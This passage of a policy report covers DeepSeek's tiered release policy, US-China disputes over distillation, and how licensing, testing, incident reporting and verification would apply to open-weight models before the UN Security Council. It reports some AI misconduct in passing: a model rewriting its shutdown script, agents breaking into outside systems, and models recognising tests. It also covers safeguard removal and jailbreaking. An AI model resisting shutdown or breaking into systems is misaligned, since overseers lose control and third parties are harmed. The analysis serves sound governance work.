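| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis of red lines, safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A written internal finding that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

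If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability.

#### A standard that moves

The tiers compare a model with its competitors. This makes some sense, because a model weaker than one already available for download gives an attacker little new. But the standard shifts whenever someone else releases a stronger model. If Moonshot published one, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. If several companies adopted the same rule, each release would make the next easier to justify.

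The tiers also fit misuse better than loss of control. Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro was behind the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which would probably put it in L1. DeepSeek could then, without asking the committee, release the weights of a model that rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of relevant cases. The basic safety assessment is supposed to cover a model's tendencies, so it might still stop the release, but that depends on DeepSeek's threshold for passing, which the press accounts of the policy don't give.

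#### Who can say no?

The ethics committee will have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from departments such as management, security, law and product. It may invite outside experts if it sees a need. Most of the people deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release will therefore work for the company that wants to release it, and some will come from the teams that built it. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

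This is close to what Altman proposed to the Council, but it lacks the common standards that would let governments compare the evidence. If DeepSeek finds that an L3 model is safe enough, it will record that finding internally, and the published accounts describe no requirement to show the record to anyone else.

The controls also come late. The policy covers risk from development onwards, but the measures the press describes take effect when DeepSeek decides whether to release a model. Two American developers had already held back training by then. According to 刘, OpenAI said in November that it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

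#### What DeepSeek still keeps to itself

The 12-page document is only a summary, according to its title. Press accounts of it name no committee members, give no tier for any existing model, and mention no channel for whistleblowers, which the Future of Life Institute had asked for in July. The 2025 evaluation of frontier risks has apparently never been published.

DeepSeek's published record also contains no disclosure like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic made about their agents in the summer of 2026. Perhaps no DeepSeek model has done anything similar, or the company may have missed it, because it cannot see what its models do when people run them on their own computers. All four briefers asked the Council for better reporting of incidents, the area in which DeepSeek has published the least.

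## How did rivalry between the United States and China surround the invitation?

If DeepSeek had spoken, it would have shared the platform with Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both accused it of copying their models. Anthropic did so publicly in February 2026, and OpenAI did so to American lawmakers. Michael Kratsios, who represented the United States at the meeting, had accused Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, of theft in July. The US government had also approved, but not carried out, a plan to put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist. Anyone deciding whether to send a speaker would have known all this, but it does not explain DeepSeek's absence, for which nobody has given a public reason.

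### A blacklisting on hold

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign companies and organisations it considers a security or foreign-policy risk. American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to anyone on it, and officials will probably refuse one. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, published on 16 June 2026, a committee of officials from several departments approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025. The Commerce Department never published the decision, so it had no legal effect.

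More than 100 other companies were in the same position, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The United States had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, complained that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool.

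Most of the case against DeepSeek comes from an unnamed State Department official, who told Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official also said it had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. The article gives no evidence for either claim.

China's foreign ministry responded to the June story by urging the United States to stop using trade and technology as political weapons. The Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) also quoted the view that the delay, if real, was a "positive signal" for relations.

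The Entity List restricts trade, so even a published listing would not have barred DeepSeek from addressing the Security Council. But the United States could publish the listing at any time, and a company in that position might want to avoid attention in New York or welcome a chance to look responsible there.

### How distillation works

The accusations from Anthropic and OpenAI concern distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer can also prompt the strong model to write out its reasoning, which gives the weaker model worked examples, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts. The grades then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

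Developers routinely use their own models' outputs to train smaller, cheaper versions. In 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The dispute is about doing this with a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers got around this by using resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

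Anthropic accused three companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was trying to obtain, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
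| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

DeepSeek is listed first in the accusation but accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. That many exchanges could still be useful, since DeepSeek trained families of small models on 800,000 examples, but they could hardly be enough to reproduce Claude.

Anthropic said that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training data in bulk. It also said that DeepSeek had Claude take questions about dissidents and party leaders and write alternatives that would pass censorship, probably to train its own models to steer users away from such subjects.

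#### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It also said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders cannot check it.

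Anthropic has an interest in being believed, because it competes with the three Chinese labs it accused and supports restricting their access to chips. Its accusation is more credible because it names the companies and describes their methods, which gives them specific claims to refute. None of the three had publicly replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek rarely responds to anyone in public, so its silence is weak evidence of whether the accusation is true.

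Anthropic also argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and that publishing their weights spreads the danger. DeepSeek's own tests showed that R1 was easy to jailbreak without its filter, but they do not show that distillation was the cause. A developer could also add its own safeguards after copying a model's skills.

### The accusation against Moonshot

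The US government took up the companies' complaint. In a memo dated 23 April, Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

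Kratsios made a much more specific accusation on 22 July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. He wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* quoted him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform that could avoid detection by switching quickly between ways of reaching American models. He did not say how the government knew this.

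Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably to train its models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded".

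#### Was there enough time?

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness World Record. Shen (2026) reports this reply in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, where several AI experts also called the American accusations political or reckless.

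Xian's dates leave out Anthropic's first launch of Fable, on 9 June. The US government had the model withdrawn soon afterwards, but a determined company could already have begun collecting its answers, several weeks before K3 came out. The company would not have needed to train its whole model in those weeks, because developers can add distilled answers near the end of training. K3 is very unlikely to be simply a copy of Fable, since most of the work on a model of that size must have come earlier, but Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers to help finish it.

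Anthropic provided a little more support for Kratsios's accusation in September. The overview of its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports a case of illicit distillation involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but does not identify the company involved.

OpenAI was more cautious. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

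#### Is it theft?

Kratsios called distillation vital to open innovation and did not object to it in general. Axios interpreted his comments as distinguishing authorised or small-scale distillation from large campaigns that use fake accounts or hidden access, or that breach a company's terms.

Some of the experts in Shen's article pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so copying it is not theft of intellectual property. CyberScoop added that critics accuse the American companies of building their models from other people's work, mostly without consent or payment. Both points weaken the case for calling the copying "theft", but they do little to excuse the thousands of fake accounts that Anthropic alleges, because a company can deceive its supplier without breaking copyright law.

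China's commerce ministry replied formally on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The ministry called the accusations unsupported by evidence or law and described them as "hegemonic behavior". It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

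Neither Kratsios nor the ministry offered evidence for their charges of distillation. The ministry's point about the start-ups is stronger, because many American businesses want cheap open-weight models and sanctions on Chinese developers could hurt them too.

#### A larger accusation before the meeting

Anthropic expanded its accusations on 10 September, 13 days before Amodei addressed the Council. It now said that seven China-based developers had run distillation campaigns, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

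The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed the largest number of exchanges, more than 151 million between May and July, to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 800 per account, which looks much more like automated collection than ordinary use. The total is about nine times what Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined in February, though some of the increase may reflect better detection.

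### Amodei's views on chips

Amodei had wanted to limit Chinese access to advanced chips long before he appeared at the Council. In his January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that well-enforced controls were the main thing that could keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need to match the leading American developers. He thought the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead if China could not get those chips. Otherwise, he expected both countries to have extremely capable AI, and feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses.

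He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek itself as an adversary. Its researchers struck him as smart, curious people who wanted to make useful technology, but they answered to an authoritarian government. A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Anthropic used the distillation campaigns to argue for chip controls. Some people see the rapid progress of Chinese models as proof that these controls do not work. Anthropic replied that much of this progress came from American models, and that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips.

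This argument is hard to test because almost any result would support it. If Chinese companies fall behind, its supporters can say the controls are working, and if the companies catch up, supporters can say they must have copied and the controls should be tighter. Outsiders would need to know how much of a model's ability came from distillation, and neither Anthropic nor the Chinese companies have published that.

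The German broadcaster DW reported that limits on high-end chips had led Chinese companies to concentrate on open-source models built on "good enough" technology. But American officials suspect that the companies got the better chips anyway. One official told reporters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, possibly in violation of export controls, according to The Standard.

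A Chinese company could also use the chips without bringing them into China. The Trump administration had stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on global access to AI chips and had not replaced it by June. Reuters described this as a possible loophole for Chinese companies operating abroad.

### Fewer conversations

In July a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. It was the commission's first such trip in seven years. The delegates met officials, diplomats, think-tank experts and business representatives, but many of the meetings they wanted did not take place, including some with leading technology companies. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, said this was "itself a data point".

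Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that analysts saw the companies' decision as part of Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The two governments still wanted to talk about AI safety, but many of the channels that had helped them understand each other were narrowing.

Kuiken's statement names no company, so it does not show that DeepSeek turned the delegation away. The commission was collecting material for its annual report to Congress while American officials were accusing Moonshot of theft, so the companies also had their own reason to be careful, since anything they said might have helped the case for sanctions. China is a permanent member of the Security Council, so a company that avoided the commission might still have accepted an invitation from the council.

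#### Travel by AI staff

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. The newspaper described this as guidance, not an outright ban. It also reported that Liang Wenfeng had declined an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris.

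Liang's earlier refusal fits the prediction by Reuters' source that he would not go to New York. It is much weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek would send somebody else or speak by video, as Delangue did. A video statement would have avoided the risk of detention, but the speaker could still have said too much.

#### Reasons to speak and reasons to stay quiet

Before the meeting, the Global Times quoted Chinese analysts who thought that governing AI needed companies like DeepSeek. China's Ministry of Commerce had asked in July for more dialogue with the United States on AI, and a Chinese speaker at the Council could have helped show that the request was sincere.

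DeepSeek would also have had a sympathetic fellow speaker. Delangue, whose company Hugging Face distributes DeepSeek's models, argued for open-source tools in his speech. China's ambassador did too, and could do so without exposing DeepSeek to questions about its accounts at Anthropic or the chips it had used.

The reported travel guidance and Razdan's analysts suggest instead that the Chinese government wants to choose who speaks to foreigners and when. DeepSeek also had commercial reasons for caution. It had no published policy on severe risks in September, and its rivals could have compared any promise it made with its practice.

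#### The day of the meeting

President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on 23 September, the day the Council met. Roytburg reported that Xi and Trump were expected to discuss AI, and that Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, were expected at a state dinner for Xi.

The visit could have helped or hurt the invitation. Beijing may not have wanted a private company making unscripted remarks about dangerous AI just as Xi began talks on the subject, or it may have liked having a Chinese company appear cooperative in front of the world. Nobody involved has said the visit played any part. Between noon and 2 p.m. on the day of the meeting, Roytburg still described DeepSeek and Moonshot as invited and wrote that it was unclear whether they would attend.

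## How would the proposed rules apply to models that anyone can download?

DeepSeek publishes its leading models for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best ones on computers they control. Most of the rules proposed at the Council suit a developer that can monitor its model and switch it off. Outside verification is easier with a downloadable model. Licensing and common tests can still work if officials assess what other people could turn the model into. Someone other than the developer has to do most of the incident reporting, and rules fail if they depend on withdrawing a model or monitoring how people use it.

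### An imagined release

Suppose a Chinese company much like DeepSeek has finished a model that is about as good at hacking as the best closed models of five months earlier, and plans to publish its weights. That gap is realistic. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the two Chinese models it tested were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

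Thousands of people download the model in the first week. A hospital runs a copy on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building. A software company retrains another copy to answer customers' questions. Somebody else removes the safeguards and posts the modified model online. A criminal group then uses it to break into a bank abroad.

Criminals don't need to know how to alter a model themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skilled team can alter a model and release an unsafe version that ordinary users can run. But the paper adds that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run or retrain, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

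The foreword to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US congressional committee cites public reports about an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool for finding ways into networks, running on a DeepSeek model. It is unclear how much the model contributed, since a skilled attacker might have got in with older tools.

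### Licensing

Under Bengio's proposal, the company would need official permission before it trained or released the model. With open weights, refusing permission only works before the release. A medicines regulator can recall a drug it approved by mistake, but if an office revoked the imagined model's licence the day after the bank attack, every downloaded copy would still work. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take the files down, which stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but determined users will find copies elsewhere.

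The licensing office should set a stricter limit for an open-weight model than for a closed model with the same abilities. Tse and colleagues recommend this because a closed developer can reduce the risk by monitoring users and blocking accounts. Their advice is somewhat more credible because the Chinese developer Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, and a stricter limit would restrict Z.ai's own releases. But the framework is voluntary, and nobody has yet worked out thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

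The office could also approve a release in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights last. In the imagined case, the bank could have used the model to look for security flaws in its own systems before the criminals had it.

Staging a release delays the danger but doesn't remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model, probably GLM-5.3, about as good at building complete cyber exploits as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The finding comes from a competitor of Z.ai, but NIST, the US standards institute, also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model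 so far.

Licensing the original model also does not settle how to treat altered versions. If every change needed a new licence, the software company that retrained its copy would have to wait behind thousands of other applicants. Without that requirement, many people would be using versions the office had never approved. A workable rule would have the office judge the original by the most dangerous version that others could plausibly make from it. The office would require a new licence only from someone who adds a lot of capability, though a person who stripped out the safeguards would not apply for one.

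Licensing open-weight models also depends more on what other countries do than licensing closed models does. A government can forbid a foreign company to offer a closed model on its territory, and the company can block users there. But once a developer publishes open weights in a country without licensing, people in any country can download them.

Altman's looser rule, that a developer should make a strong case that its model will stay under human control, works less well because the developer can't vouch for people it has never met. The rule would forbid every open release of a frontier model if read strictly, but a loose reading would cover only the version the developer released and miss the one that robbed the bank in the example.

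### Common tests

The developer could run common tests before release as easily as OpenAI could. But if it tested the model only with its safeguards working, it would learn little about the version criminals would use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing the harm an open-weight model could do after malicious retraining. Testers would have to retrain the model in secure conditions to make it as dangerous as they could, and then measure the harm it could do.

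Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested maliciously retrained versions and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new capabilities relevant to biological risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge in this area. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had already scored about as well on the test.

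When a company compares its model with what people can already get, it is estimating marginal risk, meaning how much danger the release adds. This is sensible for one release but can mislead over a series of them. If ten successive releases each raised the risk of a serious attack by 5 per cent, the risk would end up about 63 per cent higher, though no single release looked alarming. DeepSeek's December policy has this weakness. A common test would need at least one limit that stays the same when somebody else publishes a stronger model.

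Tests before release could also cover how the developer chose the model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing harmful material from the data can protect against malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Nobody can recover knowledge that a model never had, although a user can still give it a dangerous document. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtering did not affect unrelated skills, while the international report warns that it may reduce useful ones. Both could be right if the lost skills are closely related to the removed material. Filtering therefore probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model that is good at repairing software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

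These tests are unreliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and reviewers have sometimes overestimated how well safeguards hold up. Unlike a closed developer, the company in the example can't correct the mistake later if it underestimates a danger, so an uncertain result should count more heavily against release.

### Incident reporting

The briefers aimed their proposals for incident reporting mainly at developers. If the criminals had used a closed model, its developer could have searched its records for their requests, closed their account and told the authorities. The developer of the downloadable model in the example has no such records, and may not know that the attack took place or that the altered version exists. Delangue wanted companies to share full agent traces, but here the only traces are on the criminals' machines.

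The duty to report would have to fall on the other organizations that have parts of the evidence. The bank has its own logs, a cloud company may have rented computers to the criminals, and a hosting platform may have the altered copy. The bank might not know which model had attacked it, just as Hugging Face did not in July, though the South Korean reports suggest that investigators sometimes find out. Developers can build identifying marks into the weights so that investigators can trace an altered copy to its source, but Tse and colleagues warn that such marks are harder to preserve in an open-weight model.

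Once somebody reports a flaw, the developer of a closed model can correct it for all its users. The company in the example can only publish a new version and hope that the hospital and the software company install it. They would need to hear about the problem first, and Altman's secure channels would not reach them because nobody has a list of who runs the model. A public notice would reach them but would also tell attackers about the flaw. The hosting platform could help by warning the accounts that downloaded the files.

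Reporting works the same way for downloadable models when an accident happens in the developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did in July. A company that plans to publish its weights also runs internal tests and can report what goes wrong in them as fully as OpenAI can.

### Verification by outsiders

AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. They found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in offensive hacking and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits. Anyone with enough computing power can run such evaluations on a published model, whereas METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the July attack.

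Amodei wanted states to be able to assess one another's frontier models. American officials can already do this with China's open-weight models, but Chinese officials have no comparable access to Claude or GPT. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the two governments would find it easier to agree on standards if both countries had frontier open-weight models, because each would give up something comparable. If only China had such models, an American proposal to restrict them might look like an excuse to hold back Chinese industry.

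However, verification often comes too late. In July, AISI planned to test Kimi K3 after Moonshot had published the weights, when no result could stop the release. Inspectors would need the weights beforehand to influence that decision. Sharing weights with inspectors a few weeks early is less risky for a company about to publish them than for a closed developer.

Inspectors also could not tell from the weights what data the developer used, which tests it skipped, or whether it has a stronger unpublished model. A certificate would cover one exact file. The hospital could check that its copy matched that file, but the certificate would not cover the software company's retrained copy, which is a different model. Even harmless retraining can unintentionally weaken safeguards, so the software company's customers could not rely on the original certificate.

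### Is openness worth the risk?

A licensing office that refused the imagined model would also deny it to the hospital. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, more than most countries or universities can spend. With open weights, local developers can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical notes, and users can keep sensitive data local. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that such models keep AI from remaining under the control of large corporations.

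AISI's figures support this argument's claim about cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But attackers benefit from low prices too. An attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

Openness also lets more people look for faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that this makes it more likely, but not certain, that somebody will find them. AISI does some safety research that requires access to the weights. Defenders benefit as well, as Hugging Face did in July.

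The claim that open weights spread power is only partly convincing. Open weights let people use a model without asking a company's permission, but they still depend on a few developers to keep publishing new models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The main argument against openness is that it spreads capability faster than safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind them in safety. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Attackers may also use open-weight models to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

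The argument is weaker for loss of control. Tse and colleagues did not list it among the risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that it does. The summer's accidents support them so far, since the models that broke into outside systems belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. But evidence could be missed, because nobody can monitor what downloaded copies do. An agent running on public weights would also not need to steal its own weights before starting another copy of itself elsewhere.

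Whether the benefits of open release outweigh the risks depends on the model. For a model that isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the international report concludes that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. For a model that can break into well-defended systems, delaying its public release would keep most of the benefits, because hospitals would get their copies some months later and banks would have time to prepare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends basing openness on demonstrated safety. But somebody would have to choose which defenders get the model early, and banks in poorer countries could easily come last.

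### How the United States treats Chinese open-weight models

The congressional report that mentions the South Korean attacks came out on 20 November 2026. Two Republican committee chairs wrote it, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they began in April by writing to companies, and they examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

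Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of its assistants handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so a rule that works through contracts between developers and customers would not cover them.

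The chairs compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American telephone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs argue that a model is harder to track than equipment, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. That is a problem, and it would also hamper incident reporting. But a model running on Airbnb's American servers doesn't need to send anything to Alibaba, and Beijing can't switch it off. The remaining danger is what the developer trained into the model, which outsiders can at least test for.

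Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairs' main recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. In the imagined case, the software company's customers could use this record to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affected them.

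The proposed ban might protect some American agencies from hidden faults in Chinese models, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading one. The criminal could also use an American open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards too. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a criminal could do with it.

None of these recommendations is law. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race with China* (2026). Hedlin also opposes banning open-weight models, and wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety. This would at least pay companies to make safeguards that are hard to remove, work that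 currently earns them little.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive state data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

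The draft covers running restricted models abroad but not foreign customers using them through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers a simplified licence for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

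Exempting public technology is sensible, because an export ban can't bring back a file that people all over the world already have. Any control on the imagined release would therefore have to come before publication. If the model contained restricted technology, the company would apparently need a licence to publish the weights, but the exemption would apply once it had published them. A company worried about the final list would have a reason to publish early.

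This comes close to the official permission that Bengio wanted, but it has a different purpose. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim, but export officials mainly have to decide whether a technology is too valuable or sensitive to export. They could easily approve a dangerous model because it contained nothing secret.

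## What can the Security Council do about AI, and what followed the meeting?

All 193 UN members have agreed, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council could legally order them to regulate their AI developers. The meeting it held on 23 September 2026 was the mildest of its options.

### From a meeting to a binding order

A meeting creates no obligations. Governments put their positions on the record and hear from the briefers. Members can also issue a joint statement, which commits only the governments that sign it. Four members did this on AI and international security at the end of 2025, according to Pytlak in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

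A presidential statement goes further, because the president issues it in the name of the whole Council. It is not legally binding, and all 15 members must accept the wording. In October 2024 the Council adopted one, drafted by Switzerland, on science, technology and innovation in general. According to Security Council Report, members committed to considering scientific advances more systematically, especially where these affect peace and security.

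One objection is enough to stop a presidential statement, so even mild wording can be hard to agree on. On 11 September 2026, twelve days before France's meeting, members were due to adopt their first such statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense, partly over new language on technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). A statement on loss of control of AI would probably have been harder still, because all 15 governments condemn terrorism but they disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI at all.

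A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Its legal effect depends largely on its verbs. States normally have to do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but anything it "urges" them to do is a recommendation.

The Council takes its strongest measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It must first find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions, such as asset freezes and trade bans, or authorise military force. It can also require every state to change its laws. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, resolution 1373 required states to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

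| Measure | Agreement needed | Legal effect | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | No objection to the month's programme | None | Several since 2023 |
| Presidential statement | All 15 members | Not binding | One in 2024, on science and technology in general |
| Resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Depends on the wording | None devoted to AI |
| Chapter VII measures | As for a resolution, plus a finding under Article 39 | Binding, and can include sanctions or force | None |

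The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide discretion to decide what counts as one. In 2014 it decided that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa did, although no government or armed group had caused it. That precedent is useful to France because there might be no culprit either if an AI system escaped human control. But the Ebola resolution did not threaten any industry that a permanent member wanted to protect, and the Council mostly used it to ask for help.

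### The veto

A permanent member can veto a resolution by voting against it, or abstain if it dislikes the text but does not want to block it. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is acting under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto binding measures against its own companies.

The United States would almost certainly do so. In the American text that the Center on International Cooperation links to, Kratsios applied his warning about global governance to dialogue "in this forum and in others", so he meant to include the Council. A resolution that put binding limits on OpenAI and Anthropic would be the kind of governance he warned against.

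China is harder to predict. It wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI and says humans must stay in control, so it might well vote for a resolution that stated both as principles. It would probably be less likely to support a licensing rule that covered open-weight models, because the rule would restrict DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba just after China's ambassador had urged countries to promote open-source models.

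Russia has fewer leading developers to protect and would be more likely to object on grounds of jurisdiction, because it wants states to set their own controls. It had also worried that the Council might pre-empt specialised UN talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons, according to Security Council Report.

These are inferences from speeches, since nobody is known to have put a draft to the Council. They still leave France in a difficult position, because the most capable closed models come from the United States and the most capable open-weight models come from China, and each country can veto any order that would bind its own developers.

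### Resolution 1540

The Council has once before required every state to control a dangerous technology in private hands. Early in 2004, the world learned that the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology. On 28 April that year, the Council unanimously adopted this requirement in resolution 1540, which the United States had promoted.

The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to pass and enforce laws against anyone who tries to get them, to guard and account for related materials, and to control their export. Governments choose their own laws and report to a committee of the Council. The committee has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, so the system relies heavily on governments being willing to comply.

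This resolution already covers part of the AI problem. Every state must prohibit groups from developing biological weapons, whether or not they use a chatbot to do it. The controls also cover technology on states' own export lists that could help someone design such weapons, so a government could in principle list a particular model.

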